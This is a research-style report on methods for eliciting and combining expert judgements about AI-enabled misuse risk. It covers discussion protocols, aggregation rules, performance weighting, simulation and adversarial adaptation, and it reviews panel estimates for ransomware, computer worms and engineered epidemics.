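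Much then depends on the facilitator, who has to get people with unusual answers to explain them without making them feel that they must change them. In the reef study, the facilitator asked those with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. An outlier may have misread the question or may know something the others don't.

Tiredness is harder to avoid. The IDEA guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. With four numbers for each estimate, each expert had to give about 200 numbers per round for the ransomware scenario, plus reasons. The guide suggests spreading long questionnaires over weeks or dividing them among several panels. Murray and colleagues spread theirs out but kept the same experts, because working on one part of an attack helps with the others. One expert gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of AI ability.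 This could reflect fatigue or a considered view that AI makes no difference to that factor, and the estimates alone don't show which.

The procedure has no effective way to stop news coverage from skewing estimates. During the reef study, the media began to report widespread coral bleaching, and participants raised their estimates for a question about it, although many of the reports concerned the warmer northern reefs and the question was about southern ones. A well-publicised AI-assisted attack during a study could have a similar effect.

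### Does discussion make estimates more accurate?

The best evidence for the IDEA protocol comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016) found that the protocol performed well against a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

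Discussion could also make a panel's average less accurate. Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel, and discussion can make everyone wrong in the same way. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined this, also with geopolitical forecasts. Discussion made the experts' judgements only modestly less independent, and the groups' gain in accuracy made up for it.

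The reef study found smaller gains. Of the 44 people who changed any best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical participant improved 67% of the guesses they changed. The group averages, which a risk model would use, improved only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussion, the groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, up from 69%, but with 13 scorable questions that amounts to one more correct range.

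Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey run and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion; the survey result was later 0.14. Better-written questions might have prevented some of these errors without any discussion. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so part of the gain may have come from answering a second time. Participants showed little sign of conforming to the group, since the typical participant changed only three best guesses.

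In the malware pilot, four people in one group started between 27% and 35% for the easiest puzzle and ended at 28% or 29% after five minutes of discussion. On the harder puzzles, the two groups' estimates diverged. One group came to think that an AI system able to solve them would make up for criminals' limited skills, and its estimates ended up higher. The other decided that solving tidy puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do the messy work of making malware. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that an expert's final answer can depend on who else is in the group. Running several groups separately, as the pilot did, at least makes this effect visible.

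Geopolitical and reef forecasters could draw on current events or monitoring data, and the researchers eventually learned whose estimates were right. Discussion about AI misuse may work less well if nobody in the group has good evidence to share. But questions about AI misuse are easy to misunderstand, and discussion seems particularly good at clearing up misunderstandings.

### One agreed distribution

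In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), the experts give a single answer as a group. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for use in health care, including SHELF, IDEA and a modified Delphi method.

SHELF also begins with private judgements. The facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely the expert thinks each value is, and the group discusses how the curves differ. The facilitator then asks what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The group agrees on one distribution to answer that question, and members don't have to adopt it as their own opinion.

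When experts must agree on a curve, the decision-maker gets a single curve with one argument behind it, and no formula has to average views that may be incompatible. But a strong personality can shape the result, and readers see less of the disagreement. If the pilot's two groups had been required to agree, they would probably have produced either a very wide curve or a compromise that neither line of reasoning supports. IDEA seems the better fit for AI misuse, because finding out where experts disagree is one of the main reasons for dividing an attack into steps.

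### Time and secrecy

The IDEA guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for one panel to answer at most 20 to 30 questions. The reef study, which used only email, a conference call and electronic forms, took five weeks from the opening call to the last answers. Organisers can go much faster, but this gives the experts less time to think. In the pilot, experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each puzzle and give a first estimate, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

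People also drop out. The reef researchers invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group to allow for dropouts, but SaferAI could find only nine for its whole ransomware study.

A question has to be specific enough for all the experts to picture the same attack, but in biology that much detail might help an attacker. Intelligence agencies may hold the best evidence about real attackers, but organisers can't show classified reports to a panel of academics and company staff. The panel may then have to answer a vaguer question without seeing all the evidence.

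Publication raises the same problem, and experts' written reasons are more sensitive than their numbers. An expert who explains why a step is hard identifies the obstacle, and one who explains how AI would help may describe a way around it. Yet outsiders need those reasons to judge whether to trust a number. Murray and colleagues published links to only a sample of their baseline risk models, without saying why. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls for "tiered disclosure", which would give some readers more detail than others. The public could then check a panel's arithmetic but would have to rely on people with fuller access to judge the reasoning.

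## Combining the answers into a risk estimate

After the second round of its ransomware study, SaferAI had nine sets of answers. A risk model needs a single value or curve for each factor, and eventually one for the whole attack. Modelers therefore have to choose one rule for combining the experts' answers and another for combining the steps of the attack. These choices can affect the estimate more than any one expert's opinion.

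### Averaging people

The most familiar rule is the mean, and the next most familiar is the median, the middle answer. Some forecasters prefer to average odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. For n experts, the rule is:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

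For probabilities in the middle of the range, the choice of rule for combining answers makes little difference. If three experts answer 30%, 40% and 60%, the mean is 43%, the median is 40% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 43%. But suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of a rare attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. The table shows the result of each rule for these answers, and how it changes if one expert revises an extreme answer.

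| Answers | Mean | Median | Average of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Highest is 20%, not 10% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 0.42% |
| Lowest is 0.0001%, not 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.14% |

The mean is more than six times the geometric mean of the odds, and one person's answer accounts for almost all of it. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median is not affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it may leave out useful knowledge from the people who gave them.

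The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories and nobody can tell whose is right, the mean makes sense, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 10% already amounts to a 2% risk. If they hold roughly the same theory and their answers differ through random error, averaging the odds is more reasonable, because it keeps overestimates from outweighing underestimates. It also handles new evidence consistently, since evidence that doubles every expert's odds also doubles the combined odds.

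The split between the malware pilot's two groups suggests that AI misuse is more like a case of rival theories. That favours the mean, as long as readers can also see the separate answers, because a mean of 2.3% could come from people who disagree sharply or from five people who all said about 2%. Murray and colleagues use medians in the summary that experts discuss between rounds, to limit the influence of outliers, but their final method gives every expert equal weight, as a mean does.

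### Weights earned on test questions

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better estimators than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which tests experts on proxy questions and weights them by their performance.

For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares actually observed over N questions s₁ to s₄. The mismatch between them is:

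I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin contributes nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck:

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2 × N × I)

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard approximation for chance deviations across four bins.

An expert could score well on calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an information score. For each question the organisers set a background range that covers everyone's answers, and r₁ to r₄ are the shares of it that the expert's four bins take up:

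information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The score is the average over all questions, and it rises as the expert's ranges narrow. The weight is then:

weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the organisers scale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten proxy questions. Anna's 5%-to-95% ranges miss the truth twice, once on each side, and the other eight answers split evenly around her middle values. Her calibration score is 0.83. Ben misses four times, also evenly, and scores 0.10. Even if Ben's information score is 2 and Anna's is 1, Anna gets about 80% of the weight. With six misses, Ben's calibration score would be about 0.002 and he would have almost no influence. The method deliberately makes the weights depend mostly on calibration, but this also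 means that a couple of unlucky questions can remove most of an expert's weight.

The evidence that performance weighting beats equal weighting is fairly good, but less decisive than it first looks. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches across 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but this favors performance weighting. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 studies. A similar test by Robert Clemen in 2008 had found them ahead in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, though Cooke argued that Clemen's test was biased against them.

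Colson and Cooke compared performance-weighted and equally weighted answers by multiplying calibration by information, the same product used to set the performance weights. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but they scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. Someone who mainly fears an overconfident risk estimate might reasonably prefer equal weights.

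For AI misuse, the choice is currently mostly theoretical because suitable proxy questions are scarce. A good proxy question requires the same skill as the real one. Organisers could ask cybersecurity experts how many ransomware attacks an agency will record next quarter, but that would test their knowledge of crime, not their ability to infer from a solved puzzle what criminals could do. Past incidents don't help much either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that sources differ widely on the damage, and that public records of software flaws usually don't mention whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to tell how they would have done without it.

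Uplift studies are probably the most promising source of questions for scoring experts, since experts can predict the results before publication. Murray and colleagues hope to preregister such predictions for cybersecurity studies. But each study is expensive, and Cooke's method needs about ten questions before the scores mean much. Researchers who test language models face the same shortage of questions.

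### Why best guesses can't simply be multiplied

Once the experts' answers are in hand, the steps have to be put together. Take an invented attack with four steps:

without AI: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.06

with AI: 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.118

The chance of a successful attack nearly doubled, even though the probability of success rose by no more than ten percentage points at any step and didn't rise at all at the last. If attackers also make 450 attempts a year instead of 200, expected successes rise from 12 a year to about 53.

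There is no single way to divide that rise between better attacks and more attempts. Better attacks alone would add about 12 successes a year and more attempts alone would add 15, but together they add 41. The Shapley value is one way to divide the total. It averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could occur, which assigns about 19 of the extra successes to better attacks and 22 to more attempts.

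This arithmetic is correct if each number is an average success rate and if uncertainty about one step is unrelated to uncertainty about the others. But experts give best guesses, and Murray and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to report the value they find most likely rather than the average of all the values they consider possible. When the range extends further above the best guess than below it, as it often does for small probabilities, the average is higher than the best guess.

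The usual remedy is to turn each answer into a curve. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

height at x ∝ x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

most likely value = (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2), if both exceed 1

average = α ÷ (α + β)

An expert whose best guess is 20%, and who is 90% confident that the truth lies between 6% and 58%, matches the beta curve with α = 2 and β = 5, which has an average of 28.6%. If four steps all have this curve, the best guesses multiply to 0.16% and the averages to 0.67%, so multiplying the best guesses understates the expected chance of success by a factor of about four. The 0.16% figure is also not the most likely value for the whole attack, and it has no other useful interpretation.

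An expert gives three numbers, a best guess and the two ends of a range, but a beta curve has only two adjustable parameters. A program therefore searches for the closest fit, which may be poor if the answers are unusual.

Quantities such as attempts or damage have no natural ceiling, so for these SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a beta curve stretched between a lowest and a highest value. Its average is:

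average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an attack would most likely cause $2 million in damage but could cause anywhere from $1 million to $15 million, the average is $4 million. The probability curve treats the two ends of this range as absolute limits. An expert's "highest plausible value" is not an absolute limit, so the program moves the ends until the curve matches the expert's stated confidence.

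The curve still needs a cutoff, and it describes uncertainty about the average attack, not the spread from small attacks to disastrous ones. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably understates total damage when a few enormous losses account for much of it, and they recommend a separate model for such cases.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

Multiplying curves by hand is impractical, so SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the algebra with a very large number of random draws:

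1. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances for each.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
3. Combine the values using the risk model's rules, including AND, OR and CHOICE where a step has several parts, and record the yearly damage.
4. Repeat many thousands of times.

Using the same expert's estimates for every step in a run keeps that expert's view of the attack intact. Suppose one expert puts each of four steps at 30% and another puts each at 60%. Their separate results are 0.8% and 13%, with a mean of 6.9%. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 45% per step and 4.1% overall, which reflects neither expert's view and is well below the mean of their separate results. It would also hide how far apart the experts are.

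The recorded results form a distribution of the total, which gives an average, a median and the share of runs above any chosen threshold. The average and median can differ a lot. In the human panel's results for the ransomware scenario, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of runs produced very high damage. A report that gave only the median would have left out most of the effect of those runs.

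If 10% of the runs exceed $1 billion, the panel's answers imply a 10% chance that the *average* yearly loss is that high. This is easy to misread as a 10% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year. Murray and colleagues simulate uncertainty about the averages but leave out random variation from year to year. Even if everyone knew that attackers would average exactly 12 successes a year, the count in any one year could easily be anywhere from 6 to 19, assuming the successes occur independently.

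### Steps that rise and fall together

The simulation draws each of an expert's factors separately, which assumes that the expert's errors at different steps are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this kind of assumption "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an expert who underestimates the system at one step is likely to underestimate it at the other.

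The effect can be large. For the four identical curves from before, each with a best guess of 20%, the expected chance of completing all four steps is 0.67% if the uncertainties are independent. It rises to 2.4% if they are perfectly correlated, so that all four rates are high or low together, even though the expert's answers to the individual questions are the same.

Murray and colleagues have a partial reply. Every estimate in their model assumes a particular level of AI ability, so the most obvious common cause is fixed before sampling begins. Sampling from one expert at a time accounts for another common cause, that expert's general optimism or pessimism. Neither accounts for the expert's doubt about what a solved puzzle implies for real attacks, and this doubt affects almost every step.

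The organisers can use better methods to represent how the factors are related. They can add a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, and let several steps depend on it. Or they can use a copula, a formula that specifies how strongly the factors move together without changing each factor's own probability distribution. Murray and colleagues chose not to use copulas in their cyber models, to keep them simple. This is reasonable because someone has to estimate the strength of the link between each pair of factors, and five factors form 10 pairs while ten form 45. With so little data, those extra guesses may add more uncertainty than they remove.

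A simpler option would be to run the simulation twice, once with independent draws and once with every factor drawn at the same percentile, and publish both averages. When the factors are simply multiplied together, the second run gives the highest average their individual distributions allow. If a decision would be the same at 0.67% and at 2.4%, there is no need to estimate 45 correlations.

### Routes nobody listed

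A risk model can only add up the attacks somebody thought to include. Within a step, a leak term can stand in for the unlisted routes. With the leak written as λ, the OR rule becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With two routes at 30% and 20%, a leak of 10% raises the result from 44% to just under 50%. The 10% is hard to choose. Experts could estimate it, but people are bad at noticing what a list omits. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people lists of reasons why a car might fail to start. When major causes were removed from the list, people put far too little of the missing probability under "other".

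A model can also omit whole pathways, and no leak term inside a step will account for them. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concluded that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a company choose which of two safeguards to buy, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release, because the omitted attacks might push the total over the limit.

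The workshop suggested building several models with different structures and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, and a decision-maker may need only that ranking. Comparing models only helps if their authors don't all overlook the same things, which they may well do if they start from the same catalogue of attack tactics and the same incident reports.

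### Attackers who adapt

The most fundamental objection to these risk models is that they treat attackers' decisions as if they were accidents. Engineers developed this kind of calculation for reactors, where equipment faults aren't deliberate, whereas attackers choose when to act based on what defenders have inspected.

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk drew this objection. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the probability models were far more detailed than the data could support. The review committee also objected that the assessment modelled some of the terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. Real attackers respond to what defenders do and to what they expect defenders to do. The committee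 wanted models in which terrorists observe American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended using probabilities. In their view, an attack probability is a statement of belief that assumes the present defences and the attackers' present motives and abilities. If the defences change, the analysts estimate again. They saw no fundamental difference between these assumptions and those behind any natural-hazard estimate.

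They also pointed out that avoiding numbers has its own dangers. A 1951 US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and the people who had agreed on those words turned out to have meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that even perfectly calibrated estimates can lead to the wrong defence. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths it would cause to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths each would cause to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend protecting heavily against it.

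But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The earlier analysis used the right probabilities, 30% and 60%, but went wrong because it ignored what the attacker could learn before choosing.

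A second example from Brown and Cox bears directly on the baselines that AI studies take from past attacks. In their invented records, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so A looks like the weak spot. But elite attackers had mostly used A, while ordinary ones had mostly used B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
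| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. A defender who strengthens defences against type A and drives attackers to type B will roughly double the attackers' success rate. AI could cause a similar shift without a change in defences, by altering which attackers choose which type of attack.

Publishing the estimates may also change the risk. Attackers could avoid the attacks that defenders rank as most likely, making those attacks less likely than estimated, or they could choose the ones that defenders consider most likely to succeed, making those more likely.

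Brown and Cox propose that the defender list the attack probabilities consistent with what he knows, then choose the defence that does least badly across all of them. In the first example, if the attacker can't investigate in advance, protecting only against B leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 for light protection against both. If the attacker can investigate both plans, and uses A whenever both would work, protecting only against B leaves 342,000 expected deaths and light protection leaves 144,000. Light protection therefore leaves 60,000 more expected deaths in the first case but 198,000 fewer in the second. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) offers another alternative, a model in which the defender prepares, the attacker chooses and the defender then responds.

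The argument continued in the journal's letters. According to Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic was right, but Ezell also had a point, because a model of an attacker's choices needs assumptions about the attacker's aims, information and rationality, and experts would have to supply most of those too.

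SaferAI's approach is close to that of Ezell and colleagues, since it fixes the attacker, the target and the defences before anyone estimates a probability. This seems reasonable for forecasting damage from common cybercrime over the next year, because there are many criminals, their motives are mostly financial, and there are records of how they behave as a group. It is much less safe for choosing which step of an attack to defend, which Murray and colleagues list among the main uses of their models, because attackers may move to another step or another kind of target. The objection is strongest for biological attacks, where a single person's decision could account for most of the harm and there is hardly any record to learn from.

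Risk models can include adaptation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions factors that change over time, rules for how defenders respond, and simulations in which attackers and defenders act on their own. Each adds quantities that experts would have to estimate. The other option is to keep the models simple and redo them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the people or money to keep up.

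## What expert panels have estimated

Few expert panels have put numbers on the risk of AI misuse, and most of them were small. They mostly agree that AI raises the risk. When panels estimated the same risk with and without a capable AI system, the estimate with AI was usually two to seven times higher. Their estimates of the risk without AI differ far more, often because the panels were answering different questions.

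### Malware and ransomware

SaferAI asked the narrowest question in its pilot and published the individual answers. Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of early 2025 would raise the criminals' chance of producing working malware from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a system able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The table shows the final estimates of the two discussion groups. Seven people gave estimates for the first two puzzles and five for the rest.

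| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

The estimate for the systems of the time depends on the first two rows, where the answers are fairly close together. The estimate for a system that solves the whole benchmark is much less reliable, because participants disagreed about the hardest puzzle. Their final answers for it averaged 58%, but none fell between 38% and 70%. Three people thought a system that could solve it would nearly triple the criminals' chances, and two thought it would raise them by about half.

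The experts' written reasons suggest that some of them judged a puzzle's difficulty by how hard they found it themselves. One member of Group A found the four-hour puzzle very impressive but admitted not following every stage. Another warned that someone bad at Java, the programming language used in the last puzzle, might overestimate how hard that puzzle was. A member of Group B could not have solved the four-hour puzzle in four hours but still gave an estimate of no more than 35%, because building good tools around a language model is hard. After the next discussion, the same person decided to focus less on whether a puzzle was difficult and more on whether it resembled a real network.

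Murray and colleagues doubt that more puzzles of this kind would settle the matter. They suggest that the biggest uncertainty may be about which measurements are relevant to real attacks. That seems right, since a higher Cybench score would give Group B no reason to change its mind.

In the later ransomware study, nine experts estimated ten factors covering a whole attack. Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about the quantities also grew as the assumed AI system became more capable, while disagreement about the probabilities stayed about the same.

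Murray and colleagues point out that the ceiling on probabilities may explain some of this. But whatever the cause, the disagreement about quantities carries through to the total. The panel's distribution for yearly damage became more skewed towards very large losses at each higher level of AI ability. This is a difficulty for a method based on hacking puzzles, because puzzle results provide little information about how many people will turn to crime or how much a victim will pay.

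Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider plausible ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. They measured this with a Spearman correlation, which shows how closely two rankings match. A correlation of 1 means that ranges were always wider when best guesses were further from the average, and 0 means no such link. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

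The expert who scored 0.08 was about as sure of unusual answers as of ordinary ones. This could be overconfidence, but someone who has handled real ransomware cases might have good reason to be sure of a figure that eight colleagues dispute. The score also can't be used to detect an error that all the experts share. Ranking dollar and percentage questions together would automatically raise the score, because dollar answers produce both wider ranges and larger distances.

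Estimates rose more steeply for the factors tied to BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, than for those tied to Cybench, which uses puzzles. The experts may have found real flaws more informative than puzzles. Or the steeper rise may reflect the organisers' choice of tasks, if the five from BountyBench covered a wider range of difficulty.

This is the only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios for which a human panel estimated AI's effect. The published results for the other eight are based on language models' answers, so the finding that current AI raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios mostly reflects those answers rather than expert opinion. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions yet.

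### Worms

A ransomware group usually attacks one company at a time, whereas a worm copies itself from computer to computer, so a single release can damage thousands of companies. WannaCry and NotPetya both did this in 2017. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, put the damage from WannaCry at about $1 billion and from NotPetya at about $10 billion. They think worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

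Amateurs released many worms before 2005, but security has since improved enough that they can no longer make major ones. The two worms of 2017 both relied on attack code that the US National Security Agency developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for code of this quality, which takes control of widely used software without anyone having to click on anything. They argue that writing one is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed.

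For the capability condition, respondents had to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey. Of 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts took part in July and August 2025. All 13 superforecasters but only 4 of the experts answered a second wave that winter. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research, which left out the authors' own probabilities, and earned about $700 on average. They did not discuss their answers with each other. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, so they were not entirely outsiders.

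Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways. The first used a small risk model with five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, the model multiplies the chance that its members can launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them is willing to, which gives the chance of an attack. The OR rule combines the five results into the chance that at least one class attacks. Multiplying this chance by the damage per worm gives the expected yearly damage.

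Suppose there is a 50% chance that a class of actors contains someone willing to attack. If the chance that the class is able to attack rises from 2% to 25%, the chance that it does attack rises from 1% to 12.5%. Respondents estimated ability and willingness, while Halstead and Righetti set the damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion. In this model, AI that met the condition would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. This estimate counts only the first major worm, because a first attack might prompt either better defences or imitators.

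In the model, either everyone in a class can launch the worm or no one can. This probably understates the risk for large classes. If a quarter of hackers can write an elite exploit and ten hackers are willing to use one, the chance that at least one of the ten can write it is about 94%, assuming their abilities are independent. The model would use 25%. Halstead and Righetti now think a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

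The second way was to ask about the outcome directly. The median expert's probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41% under the condition, and the median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%. The median expert's estimate of the total damage from all such worms in 2026 rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

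Halstead and Righetti find the $15 billion and $10 billion baselines implausible. Since 2009 only two destructive worms have caused more than $1 billion in damage each, and their combined damage averages less than $1 billion a year. The format of the question probably explains part of the gap. Respondents gave a probability for each of several bands of damage, and the organisers multiplied each probability by the damage in its band and summed the results. The median superforecaster put 0.1% on damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. At the band's midpoint of $5.5 trillion, this answer alone contributes $5.5 billion a year. The same forecaster's 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion contributes at most $350 million.

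So the total depends mainly on whether someone writes 0.1% or 0.01% in the top band, and few people can tell those probabilities apart by intuition. The top band also starts far above the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti treat as a rough upper limit for one worm. Respondents could correct the calculated totals, and the medians above are based on the totals they confirmed. The multiples are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, since someone who overstates the damage by the same factor in both cases still gets the ratio right.

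The authors, the experts and the superforecasters mostly gave estimates of total risk within a factor of ten of one another. They disagreed considerably about which attackers the risk would come from, particularly about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-tier attackers are. This disagreement makes the similarity of their totals less reassuring.

Survey respondents thought that keeping a system behind a company's servers, with refusals and protection against jailbreaks, would mainly stop amateurs. This safeguard should therefore matter more to someone who expects amateurs to cause most of the damage than to someone worried about states. Respondents also considered giving selected defenders a four-month head start before anyone could download the system. The median respondent expected both policies to reduce the risk, but opinions on how much varied widely, and several people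 doubted that four months was long enough. All these answers predate Claude Mythos, the Anthropic system that made AI much better at writing exploits in 2026.

### Epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute published a larger study in biology, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in July 2025. More than half of its 46 experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biology. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other biologists, but the panel was still much broader than any in cybersecurity.

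The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. If those rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher. The 22 generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The fivefold rise is between two group medians. Different experts may have given the median estimate each time, so the typical expert may not have raised their own estimate fivefold.

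Experts in the study gave estimates for thirteen capabilities, and these didn't always rise with the apparent strength of the condition. When experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, slightly below the figure for the troubleshooting test, although success in a laboratory seems like much stronger evidence of danger than a test score. The experts may have reasoned that a system as good as the best virologists would also help trained biologists. The difference is also small enough to be noise, or perhaps any alarming result about AI moves estimates to somewhere above 1%, largely regardless of the result.

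Experts also reconsidered the influenza scenario with two safeguards in place: companies would keep their most capable systems on their own servers and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would legally require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI.

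The worm survey produced no such clear result. One likely reason is that a biological attacker needs physical materials, so screening could stop the order even after an AI system has helped, while software attacks have no equivalent supplier. But respondents to the biology question had to assume that the measures were in place, so their estimates leave out the chance that governments never pass the law or that somebody releases an equally capable system for download.

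A later panel answered a similar question with evidence from a laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues found that the forecast chance of a large outbreak only doubled under a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which people using AI had a fivefold advantage. Most forecasters had also slightly lowered their outbreak estimates after seeing the real trial's results, and their forecasts moved closer together once they had also seen each other's.

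Righetti asked a narrower question than the institute did, about epidemics that a single person or a very small group starts deliberately. He multiplied six factors:

- the number of people of a given type
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would get through without the authorities stopping them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
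- the number of deaths if it does

He did this for three types of people, namely those with laboratory doctorates, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else with enough money.

Without further AI progress, Righetti's model gives about 89,000 people who could carry out the technical work and a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the number of capable people would rise to 981,000 and the yearly chance to 1.05%. The risk rises proportionally less than the number of people because most of the newly capable people are not trained virologists, and Righetti judges people without laboratory doctorates to be much less likely to try. If AI could also identify more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance would rise only to 1.3%, but the epidemics would be deadlier.

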